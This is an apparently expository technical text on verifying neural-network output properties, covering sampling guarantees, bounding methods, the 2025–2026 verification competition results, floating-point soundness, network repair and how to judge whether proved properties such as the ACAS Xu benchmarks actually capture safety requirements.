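*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a method for finding where the safe inputs are as well as how many there are. It runs the network on n random inputs from a region. It lists the region as safe if all the outputs are safe and discards it if all are unsafe. Otherwise, it divides the region and repeats the test on each part.

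The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction R of a region is safe, the chance that n random inputs are all safe is less than R^n. A region that passes is therefore at least a fraction R safe, with confidence

α = 1 − R^n

The table shows how many safe runs in a row this requires for a confidence of 99 percent.

| Share of the region that must be safe | Runs needed without a failure |
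|---|---|
| 99 percent | 459 |
| 99.9 percent | 4,603 |
| 99.9999 percent (one failure in a million) | about 4.6 million |

The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which is the method's main advantage over exact counting. But a small sample is weak evidence. In a toy example, Marzari and colleagues conclude from two safe runs that the region is completely safe. By their formula, two safe runs give only 2 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the region is safe.

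Testing many regions also creates more chances for error. With 1,000 regions each tested at 99 percent confidence, up to ten could pass wrongly on average. Increasing the runs per region from 459 to 1,146 is enough to give 99 percent confidence about all of them at once.

ε-ProVe is not sound in the sense that verifiers are, because a region that passes can still contain counterexamples. The small network with a hidden peak at x1 = 0.55 violates y ≤ 1.5 on about 0.3 percent of its inputs. A test with 459 random runs misses all of them about a quarter of the time. The resulting claim, that at least 99 percent of the inputs are safe, would be true, but an attacker could still look for the peak and use it.

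A random sample can support a claim about failures in use only if each kind of input appears in it as often as in use. Uniform samples from a box of distances and speeds do not meet this condition, because aircraft spend most of their time in a small part of the box. Engineers can sample from flight records instead, but 4.6 million independent encounters are hard to collect, and the estimate no longer applies if traffic patterns change.

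An output predicate can still help with a frequency requirement. If engineers can show that at most one in a million inputs in use falls outside a certain set, and a verifier proves the predicate on that set, then the network fails in at most one in a million runs on average. The proof is exact, but the engineers' claim depends on knowing how often rare inputs occur, and a few years of ordinary records may contain none of them.

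## Checking the property and acting on the answer

A verifier has to check an encoded property for every input in the set with a finite amount of work. The simplest way is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers.

### Intervals and splitting

Take the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs,

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the output predicate y ≤ 1.5. Xiang and colleagues compute an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. The largest value of a weighted sum combines the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. The smallest value does the reverse. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval of its outputs. (The printed formulas omit this last step.)

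| Quantity | Whole input square | x2 from 0 to 0.5 | x2 from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first calculation puts y between 0 and 2, which over-approximates the true output set, the interval from 0 to 1. The calculated interval overlaps the unsafe set, so it doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input produces 2. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if each had its own x2, when the first term reaches 1 only if x2 is 0 and the second only if x2 is 1.

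Halving the range of x2 reduces this error. The output is at most 1.5 on each half, and the halves cover the whole square, so the property holds. Halving the range of x1 instead would not be enough, because the half that contains x1 = 1 still has an upper bound of 2.

### How the predicate guides the splitting

Xiang and colleagues use the unsafe set to decide which boxes of inputs to split. If a box's output interval does not overlap the unsafe set, the method discards the box as safe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half. It returns "safe" when no boxes are left, and "uncertain" if it reaches a box smaller than a chosen size whose output interval still overlaps the unsafe set.

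Suppose the limit for the small network is 1.2. A box passes if its largest x1 plus the width of its x2 range is at most 1.2. A box whose x1 is at most 0.5 can have an x2 range 0.7 wide, but if x1 reaches 1, the range can be only 0.2 wide. So the boxes need to be small only where the outputs come close to the limit.

On the random network described earlier, this method used under 4 percent as many boxes and about 7 percent as much time as the researchers' previous method, which divided the input set evenly. For the robot arm, it needed 15 boxes instead of 729. Both comparisons are with a single earlier method on very small networks.

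The method can also fail to prove a true property. The small network satisfies y ≤ 1, but for any box that includes x1 = 1, the upper bound is 1 plus the width of the x2 range. The bound stays above 1 no matter how small the boxes are, so the answer is "uncertain".

Splitting input ranges also becomes impractical when a network has many inputs. Xiang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and let the nine pixels in one corner of an image vary. They needed 512 bisections to prove that the label could not change. Halving each of nine ranges once also gives 512 boxes, and halving the ranges of all 784 pixels in a standard digit image would give 2^784.

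### Why an exact answer can take so long

Verifiers can split the problem into cases by neuron state instead of by input. Once every ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and finding a counterexample is a routine calculation. Checking every on-off combination is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each neuron.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace the result to Katz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into ReLU networks. In such a puzzle, every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause must be true. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is exactly when

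ReLU(c − a − b) = 1

It is 0 for all other values. A network can add up one such term per clause and output 1 minus the total. The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less otherwise, so a counterexample to "y < 1" solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, and on the many other problems that can be translated into one.

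NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical properties are much easier to check. But every verifier has to compromise on either running time or completeness. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, which may be exponential in the number of neurons. An incomplete verifier stops sooner but sometimes returns "unknown".

### How current verifiers work

The leading verifiers replace intervals with linear bounds, which keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If the value z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line through the function's two end points. In the small network, ReLU(x2) is just x2 and the last term is 0, so

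y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This proves the property without any splitting, because the two occurrences of x2 partly cancel. Splitting on the first neuron gives an exact result. The neuron is on when x1 ≥ x2, so y = x1, and off when x1 < x2, so y = x2. Both values are at most 1, so one split on the neuron proves y ≤ 1, whereas splitting the input into boxes cannot prove this bound, however many boxes are used.

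Branch and bound combines these two steps. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the network satisfies the property. If the bound is positive, the property holds for that case. If not, the verifier splits the case into one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, then bounds each again. The verifier has proved the property once every case has a positive bound. Most tools also search directly for counterexamples, often by following the network's gradient towards a violation. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound usually improves with each split, so their tool fixes several neurons at once and skips the cases in between. This cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 image problems.

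α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, bounds thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores anything else. They spread the weights over two processors, which lowered peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks and left the bounds identical to the last bit. A second method halved the memory but used intervals for some neurons, and on one deeper network the bounds moved by more than 700.

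### What each answer means

| Answer | What it establishes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Proved ("unsat") | No input in the set violates the predicate, if the arithmetic is exact and the verifier is correct | Check the numerical margin and, if possible, confirm with a second tool |
| Counterexample ("sat") | At least one input violates the predicate | Run that input through the deployed software |
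| Unknown or timeout | Nothing about the property | Allow more time, split the input set or try a simpler sufficient condition |

Reading "unknown" as "probably safe" can be misleading, because a tool can search for a violation and miss one that exists. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, using networks with counterexamples that gradient searches have trouble finding. Ladner and colleagues report that, of the 60 problems in the 2026 set, the verifier CORA proved 14 and gave no answer on the other 46. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of those 46.

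A counterexample also says little about how common violations are, because a verifier normally stops at the first one.

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Kaulen and colleagues report results for seven tools in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues for thirteen in July 2026. The table covers each year's regular track. "Wrong" includes answers whose counterexample was missing or failed when the organisers ran it. For 2025, the organisers counted wrong answers twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

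| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 (no tolerance) | Wrong, 2025 (with tolerance) | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
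| n2v | – | – | – | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track. Results from different years are not directly comparable, because the problems and the rules for checking counterexamples changed. Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, which writes code from instructions. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that tries a gradient search and then linear bounds without splitting. It still solved 46 percent of the problems, so a simple tool is a reasonable first step.

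The networks in both years ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
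| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, partly because some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers removed the problems that a basic method could prove. A claim that a tool "handles networks with 138 million parameters" therefore means little without a description of the input set.

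Three tools settled all 186 cases for the aircraft networks within the time limit, including property 7, whose check did not finish in 2017. All 50 problems in a new monotonicity set for these networks had counterexamples.

### Why "proved" can be wrong

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, as the `real` type in VNN-LIB allows, but a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. Consider a network that computes

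y = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 5. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so y ≤ 6 is true. In the standard 32-bit format, numbers of this size are 8 apart. At x = 5, the sum rounds to 100,000,008, and the output is 8. The proof is correct, but the deployed network violates the property.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but a designer could add the constants on purpose. The difference between x and the expression above is zero in exact arithmetic but can be nonzero on a real computer, so the designer could use it to switch on behaviour that a verifier using exact arithmetic would not detect.

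Rounding also depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and software libraries. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by at most one millionth. Wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, and all 433 additional ones were proofs previously counted as correct. SobolBox, which estimates the output range from samples, accounted for 382 of them. Its developer says that its proofs are not sound.

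Some of the other reclassified proofs may have been right. If the true maximum of y is 1.4999995, then y ≤ 1.5 holds, but with the tolerance the maximum counts as a violation. The organisers therefore changed the rule for 2026. They run each counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but that they still depend on the software.

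Adding a margin to the specification can account for rounding error. If the deployed output differs from the exact one by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact output satisfies y ≤ 1.49 guarantees y ≤ 1.5 in use. For a classifier, the margin condition described earlier can serve the same purpose. Comparing the deployed network with a high-precision version on many inputs estimates the error but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. If engineers compress the network to fewer bits before deployment, they should verify the compressed version, because compression can change the outputs much more than ordinary rounding does.

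The verifier also rounds, so a bound that should be 1.5000001 may come out as 1.4999999 and appear to prove the property. A tool can prevent this by always rounding its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this claim does not cover its faster graphics-processor mode.

### Bugs and how to find them

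Verifiers are also complicated programs with ordinary bugs. Agate's 955 wrong answers came from a last-minute error in the code that writes out counterexamples. In 2026, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers.

A wrong proof is harder to detect than a wrong counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. The competition treats a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the next best tool reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

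Problems with known answers are a better test of a verifier. In 2025, every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. In 2026, α,β-CROWN made its only mistake of the competition on this benchmark, which its own team had designed, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 50 logic puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Four tools solved all 100. CORA made one mistake, and SuperSimple made 14 despite its simple design.

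Another test needs no known answers. Every value a neuron takes when the network runs must lie within the verifier's bounds for that neuron, so a value outside them reveals an error. ACT performs this check on sampled inputs.

A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output a proof certificate that a small, separate program can check. For the small network and y ≤ 1, a certificate would list the two cases, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2, and the inequality that proves the bound in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows from the network's weights, so nobody has to repeat the search or trust the program that performed it. A certificate for a hard property may contain a very large number of cases. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on such certificates, published between 2022 and 2026, and describe requiring them in the competition as a long-term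 goal. A certificate for exact arithmetic would still not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Deciding what to correct

After a verifier reports a counterexample, engineers should first convert it back to physical units and run it through the deployed software. If the violation is real, they have to decide whether the property or the network is wrong. For example, the small network violates y ≤ 0.9 while correctly returning the larger of its two inputs, so the limit is wrong.

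If the property is wrong, the correction should come from the requirement. For example, if a counterexample describes an encounter that two aircraft cannot physically reach, the property should exclude all such encounters. Cutting out a small box around each reported counterexample would eventually produce a proof too, but the remaining input set would depend on which counterexamples the verifier found rather than on the requirement.

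### Retraining on counterexamples

If the network is at fault, engineers can train it further on the inputs where it failed. *SpecRepair* automates this by using minimums and maximums, as in the encoding for verifiers, to turn the output predicate into a number that is negative exactly when the output violates it. For property 3 of the aircraft networks, the number is

COC − min(WL, WR, SL, SR)

If COC scores 20 and every turn scores 30, the result is −10, which violates the property. If weak left scores 15 instead, the result is 5, which satisfies it. A tie gives 0, which also satisfies the property, so anyone who counts ties as violations must require a small positive margin.

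An optimiser searches the input set for counterexamples, which are points where this number is negative. The tool then resumes training with a penalty for each counterexample, equal to the size of the violation multiplied by a weight. It also keeps training on the original data so that the network stays accurate. The two steps alternate until the search finds no more counterexamples, and then a verifier checks the whole input set. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the search missed, training resumes. Because the optimiser is much faster than the verifier, the slow check typically runs only once.

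The network with a hidden peak at x1 = 0.55 violates y ≤ 1.5 at the input (0.55, 1). Training on that point could lower the output there but leave the rest of the peak, or move the peak slightly to one side, so the final check is essential.

*SpecRepair* reports more successful repairs than comparable methods, in less time and without losing accuracy, on the aircraft networks and two image tasks. Retraining is still not guaranteed to produce a safe network. It also changes weights throughout the network, so earlier proofs no longer apply and every property needs checking again. If a property contradicts the training data, as y ≤ 0.9 does for the small network, the penalty trades accuracy against safety.

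### Building the condition into the network

Engineers can also design the output layer so that it cannot produce an unsafe value. For a single range, one line of code can do this, such as a clamp. Other convex safe sets are nearly as easy, because any weighted average of safe points is also safe.

In the car example, the safe pairs of steering angle s and speed v form a triangle with corners (s, v) at (−28.75, 0), (28.75, 0) and (0, 11.5). The network can output three scores, which softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1, and the command is the weighted average of the corners. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a steering angle of 2.875 degrees and a speed of 5.75 metres per second. The command lies in the triangle whatever the scores are, so there is no need to search for counterexamples.

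This layer applies the same condition to every input. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, extend the idea to conditions that apply only in certain input regions. Suppose the predicted braking distance must be at least 961 metres when the speed is between 60 and 62 metres per second. Their design uses two predictors. G1 always meets the condition, for instance by adding a ReLU output to 961, and G0 is unrestricted. The final prediction is

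F(v) = p(v) · G0(v) + (1 − p(v)) · G1(v)

where p is 0 inside the speed range and rises towards 1 outside it. Inside the range, F equals G1 and is therefore safe. At 63 metres per second, p might be 0.63. If G0 predicts 990 metres and G1 predicts 1,000, the result is about 994, so the prediction changes smoothly as the car leaves the range.

With several regions, the design has a separate predictor for each combination of conditions that can apply at once. Inside a region, any predictor that does not enforce that region's condition gets a weight of zero. The remaining predictors all satisfy the condition, and so does their weighted average, because the safe set is convex. The guarantee holds for any network weights, even before training, so the method suits systems that keep learning in use. Ten conditions could require up to 1,024 predictors, although Mell and colleagues expect most combinations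 to be impossible in practice. The design also reveals contradictory requirements early, because no predictor can satisfy them together.

Mell and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. An advisory is unsafe in a given state if no later advisory could prevent a near collision.

| Previous advisory | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, safe network | Unsafe advice, ordinary network | Unsafe advice, safe network |
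|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 96.87% | 96.69% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 93.89% | 94.78% | 0.20% | 0% |

Enforcing safety reduced accuracy very little here, but the ordinary networks rarely gave unsafe advice to begin with. The design also needs an explicit description of each input region and a way to measure the distance to it. This is practical for altitudes and speeds but not for "all images that contain a pedestrian".

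When the safe set is not convex, the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, as with the forbidden box for sharp turns at speed. Moving an unsafe command to the nearest safe one can also cause abrupt changes. For a command inside the forbidden box, the nearest safe command may have less steering or less speed, and a tiny change in the network's output can switch between the two. With a convex safe set, the nearest safe command is unique and changes without jumps.

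The condition "never give this advice" is also non-convex when there are several alternatives, so Mell and colleagues replaced it with a stricter convex one. STOP > L120 in the road-sign example is the same kind of replacement.

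## Judging whether the properties capture the safety requirement

An assessor who receives a list of proved properties has to decide whether a network that satisfies them all would be safe. Even if every verdict is right, the list may establish very little. To see this with the aircraft networks, replace all 45 with a network that ignores its inputs and always outputs these scores:

COC = 1, WL = 0, WR = 2, SL = 2, SR = 2

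The advice is the action with the lowest score, so it is always "weak left". Properties 1 to 4 are the ones the verification competition checks on all 45 networks.

| Property | Output predicate | With the constant scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC ≤ 1500 (about 3.99 after scaling) | 1 ≤ 3.99, true |
| 2 | COC < max(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 1 < 2, true |
| 3 and 4 | COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 1 > 0, true |

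The constant network satisfies all four properties for every possible input. An aircraft that followed its advice would fly a full circle every four minutes and would turn towards any intruder on its left.

The benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has 186 checks, with these four properties checked on each of 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The constant network passes 182 checks and fails only properties 5, 6, 9 and 10. The real networks fail at least 43, mostly on property 2, so the number of checks passed is a poor measure of safety.

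If the safe sets of several properties share a point, a constant network that always outputs that point satisfies all of them. The scores above are such a point for properties 1 to 4, which restrict only the COC score. The safe sets of properties 3 and 6 share no point, because property 3 forbids COC and property 6 requires it when the intruder is far away, so the output of a network that satisfies both must depend on its input.

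Property 6 is a usefulness condition, which requires the system to do its job as well as avoid a hazard. But the benchmark checks it only on network 1,1, and the similar property 10 only on network 4,5. The constant network could replace 42 of the 45 networks without failing any check. Engineers do not always need to prove usefulness conditions, since they can also measure accuracy or count unnecessary turns in simulations. The assessor should expect a proof or measurements of this kind for every network.

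### Tracing hazards to properties

The list of hazards should come from the safety assessment of the whole system, written without reference to what a verifier can prove. The assessor can then look for a property that rules out each hazard. For the aircraft networks, part of the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Properties | Networks checked in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carries on towards an intruder straight ahead | 3, 4 | 42 of 45 |
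| It turns towards an intruder at its side | 5, 9 | 1,1 and 3,3 |
| It turns although nothing threatens it | 6, 7, 8, 10 | One for each property |
| It alternates between left and right until it is too late | None | None |

An empty row is a sign of failure unless other evidence covers the hazard. For example, no condition on a single output can rule out alternating advice, but simulations can reveal it. The developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

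A property that matches no hazard also needs an explanation. Property 1 is missing from the table because it limits a score without determining the advice. If its purpose is to protect other software that uses the score, the safety assessment should include that software.

A property can also be relevant to a hazard without ruling it out. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a program that detects developing faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that control which way it points. A missed fault could end the mission. They set out to prove that the program is locally robust. But in their accuracy tests, the program rated 14.4 percent of the most urgent cases of one fault type a level too low. Proving robustness for one of those cases would show only that the program gives the same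 wrong rating when the input changes slightly.

### Properties that contradict each other

Two properties contradict each other if some input belongs to both input sets and no output satisfies both predicates. When the input sets are boxes, the assessor can compare their ranges one input at a time, because two boxes are disjoint if their ranges for any one input do not overlap. On network 1,1, property 3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and property 6 starts at 12,000 feet, so their opposite requirements never apply to the same encounter. Only properties 1, 2 and 6 overlap on that network, and any output in which COC has the lowest score, and that score is below 1,500, satisfies all three.

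Properties can conflict as a group even when every pair of them is compatible. For example, three properties might apply to the same road-sign image and require "stop or yield", "yield or 80" and "stop or 80". Each pair permits one label, but no label satisfies all three. The assessor therefore has to check whether each group of properties with overlapping input sets allows an output that meets all their conditions.

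When two properties contradict each other, retraining the network to fix one typically keeps breaking the other. The cause is often a mismatch in conventions. For example, someone who measures angles clockwise might write a requirement for intruders on the right using angles of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, but in these networks those angles are on the left. The new property would then require strong left in the encounters for which property 5 requires strong right.

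### How much of the operating range the properties cover

For properties with physical inputs, the assessor can calculate what share of the operating range each input set covers. Here is the calculation for property 3:

| Input | Width in property 3 | Full width | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 300 ft | 60,760 ft | 0.49% |
| Angle to intruder | 0.12 rad | 6.28 rad | 1.9% |
| Intruder's relative heading | 0.042 rad | 6.28 rad | 0.66% |
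| Ownship's speed | 220 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 20% |
| Intruder's speed | 240 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s | 20% |

Property 3 covers about 2.5 × 10^−8 of the operating range, or one part in 40 million, which is the product of the shares it covers of each input's range. Property 4 covers none of the range by volume, because it fixes the heading at exactly 0. Properties 1 and 2 apply to the same set of inputs, which covers 0.02 percent. These four properties are the only ones for 40 of the 45 networks, so 99.98 percent of the operating range is unconstrained for those networks.

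Some of that range may be harmless, and much of it may be rare. The share of recorded or simulated encounters that fall inside at least one input set would be more informative, with dangerous encounters counted separately. In the head-on encounters of property 3, the aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot range in about 0.15 seconds. If the system updates once a second, fewer than one in six of these encounters will produce any advice inside the range, so property 3 does not apply to most of the advice given in the encounters it was written for.

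Unexplained gaps in coverage are another sign of failure. On network 1,1, no property covers distances between 1,800 and 12,000 feet. At a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, this gap lasts from about six seconds to one second before a collision.

Even a property with high coverage can be too weak to capture the safety requirement. Property 7 covers the full operating range of network 1,9, but it forbids only strong turns, and the constant network passes it. The assessor should therefore read each coverage figure together with the output predicate.

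### Networks that ought to fail

Another way to find gaps is to build networks with known faults and check whether they violate any of the properties. Software engineers call a similar technique mutation testing. The table shows what happens when each faulty design replaces all 45 aircraft networks.

| Faulty design | Fails among properties 1 to 4 | Fails among properties 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always advises COC | 3, 4 | 5, 9 |
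| Always advises weak left | None | 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Advises weak left in and around the input sets of 3 and 4, and COC elsewhere | None | 5, 9 |
| Swaps left and right in the real networks' advice | Same as the real networks | At least 5 and 9 |

The last design is the most worrying because a single sign error in the angles could cause it. The design turns the aircraft towards intruders that the original would avoid. Properties 1 to 4 cannot detect the swap because they treat the four turns alike, and properties 5 and 9 detect it only on networks 1,1 and 3,3.

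These tests take little work. The assessor can check a constant network without a verifier by substituting its five scores into each predicate, and can swap left and right by reordering the last layer's outputs. Each hazard should have at least one faulty network that exhibits it. If a faulty network satisfies every property, the specification is missing a property that rules out that fault.

Random changes to the weights are less informative, because if a changed network still passes, the change may have been harmless. Someone has to investigate before concluding that the properties are too weak. Testing a controller that specialists already trust, such as the original lookup table, also helps. If it fails a property, either the property is wrong or the specialists have missed a fault.

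### Where the thresholds come from

Every number in a property needs a justification that does not depend on the network or the verifier. The number might come from a physical limit, a sensor's data sheet or the largest error that the rest of the system can handle. A warning sign is a number that seems fitted to the network, such as an output limit just above the largest value the network produces, or a radius equal to the largest one the verifier could prove. The assessor can ask who set each number and when, and whether it changed after a failed proof.

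Longuet and colleagues chose their input changes in discussion with specialists. The changes include several kinds of random noise, a steady drift, missing data and a change in the signal's amplitude. They are more realistic for satellite measurements than letting every number vary independently within a small range.

However, the networks in this program classify histograms rather than the measurements themselves. Earlier code uses the measurements to estimate the friction in the wheel, then sorts the changes in friction into histograms. Noise of 1 percent in the measurements does not translate directly into a 1 percent change in each histogram value, so the justification has to cover this conversion as well as the original noise level.

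### Matching the verified network to the deployed one

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check an ONNX translation of the trained network, not the network itself. The deployed version may be another translation, compiled for a particular processor. A proof about one version does not automatically apply to the others.

When the deployed system uses the same network file as the verifier, engineers can record the file's cryptographic hash with each proof. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the hash is missing or doesn't match the deployed file, the proof may not apply to the deployed network, for example because someone retrained it after the proof. If the verifier and the deployed system use different file formats, the hashes cannot match, so engineers have to verify the deployed version or justify the translation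 between formats.

Because rounding varies between software libraries and processors, the safety record should also list the ones used in the deployed system.

When a system uses several networks, each file also has to be in the right place. Suppose an installer swaps aircraft networks 1,1 and 1,7. Both hashes still appear in the release, and every proof still holds for its file. But when the aircraft are about to lose vertical separation, the system now uses network 1,7, which fails property 3.

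The assessor should also check how much of the system the proof covers. Longuet and colleagues verified two networks with ten hidden neurons each, but they could not verify the whole program because its designers had not built it with formal verification in mind. Their proofs raise confidence in the program but do not show that it is robust.

### Specifications mined from data

Writing enough properties by hand takes a long time, so some researchers generate them from examples. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs at thresholds so that the examples in each part have similar answers. Each final part is a box of inputs, which the tool turns into a property. The property requires a classifier to output the most common label in the box, and a regressor to output a value within one standard deviation of the average answer in the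 box.

The paper compares the results with hand-written rules on a task that predicts the data rate of a mobile network from four earlier values. The rule writers assumed that a steady rise or fall would continue and that a stable rate would stay the same. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts on about 792,000 test examples.

| Rules | Examples covered | Covered examples whose true answer obeys the rules |
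|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.5% | 89.6% |
| AutoSpec | 99.98% | 71.9% |

The mined rules cover far more than the hand-written ones, but 28 percent of the correct answers violate them, so a network that predicted every data rate correctly would fail the specification. Jin and colleagues combine accuracy and coverage in one score, on which AutoSpec scores far higher than the hand-written rules. For safety, the two figures should stay separate, because wide coverage does not make up for a rule that requires a wrong answer.

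AutoSpec also gives each rule a statistical guarantee of accuracy, but the guarantee can overstate how accurate the rule is on the inputs it covers, because it divides the rule's errors by the number of examples in the whole dataset, not the number in the rule's box. A rule that covers 0.1 percent of the data and is wrong every time therefore counts as 99.9 percent accurate. On a task with 4,096 inputs, only 43 percent of the covered examples obeyed the mined rules, yet every rule passed the test of its guarantee. The calculation also assumes that someone chose the rule before seeing the data, but AutoSpec uses the same examples to create the rule and to estimate its accuracy.

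A more basic problem is that errors in the data can make a mined property wrong. Suppose a box contains 100 recorded aircraft encounters, 60 of them wrongly labeled "clear of conflict". The mined property then requires that advice, so a network that has learned the mistake passes and one that gives the right advice fails. In their verification test, Jin and colleagues used the same dataset to train the network and generate the rules, so the two could share errors. They acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce incorrect rules, and suggest keeping only rules that are very likely to be correct. Testing the rules on more data from the same source would not reveal a systematic error.

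Mined rules can still be useful as suggestions. In one case, AutoSpec's rules exposed a network that predicted a sharp drop after the data rate had risen steadily. Mined rules can also help when people cannot write rules themselves. In an intrusion detection task with 78 inputs, for example, 99.96 percent of the covered examples obeyed the mined rules. But a specialist should approve each rule before it becomes a safety requirement, and the rules should be mined from different data than the network was trained on.

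### What authorities accept as evidence

None of the main European and international documents requires a proof about a network's outputs. Most of them leave room for one.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Position on formal output properties |
|---|---|---|
| ForMuLA report | Research report from 2023 | Permits them as evidence for some objectives |
| EASA's AI concept papers | Guidance, with a third issue proposed in June 2026 | Permit them without prescribing a method |
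| EASA's proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal | Require nothing yet |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Under development in June 2026 | Requires nothing yet, but the draft includes local robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard from 2023 | Explains how to prove robustness properties |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties taking effect in stages | Permits them without mentioning them |

The clearest official support comes from ForMuLA, a joint EASA and Collins Aerospace project that studied the bearing-life networks. Its report concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key certification objectives. An output predicate is one way to state intended behaviour. The report recommends no particular method or tool and lists the limited scalability of existing tools as a challenge. EASA later described formal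 methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives" on the page of a follow-up project, which used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases.

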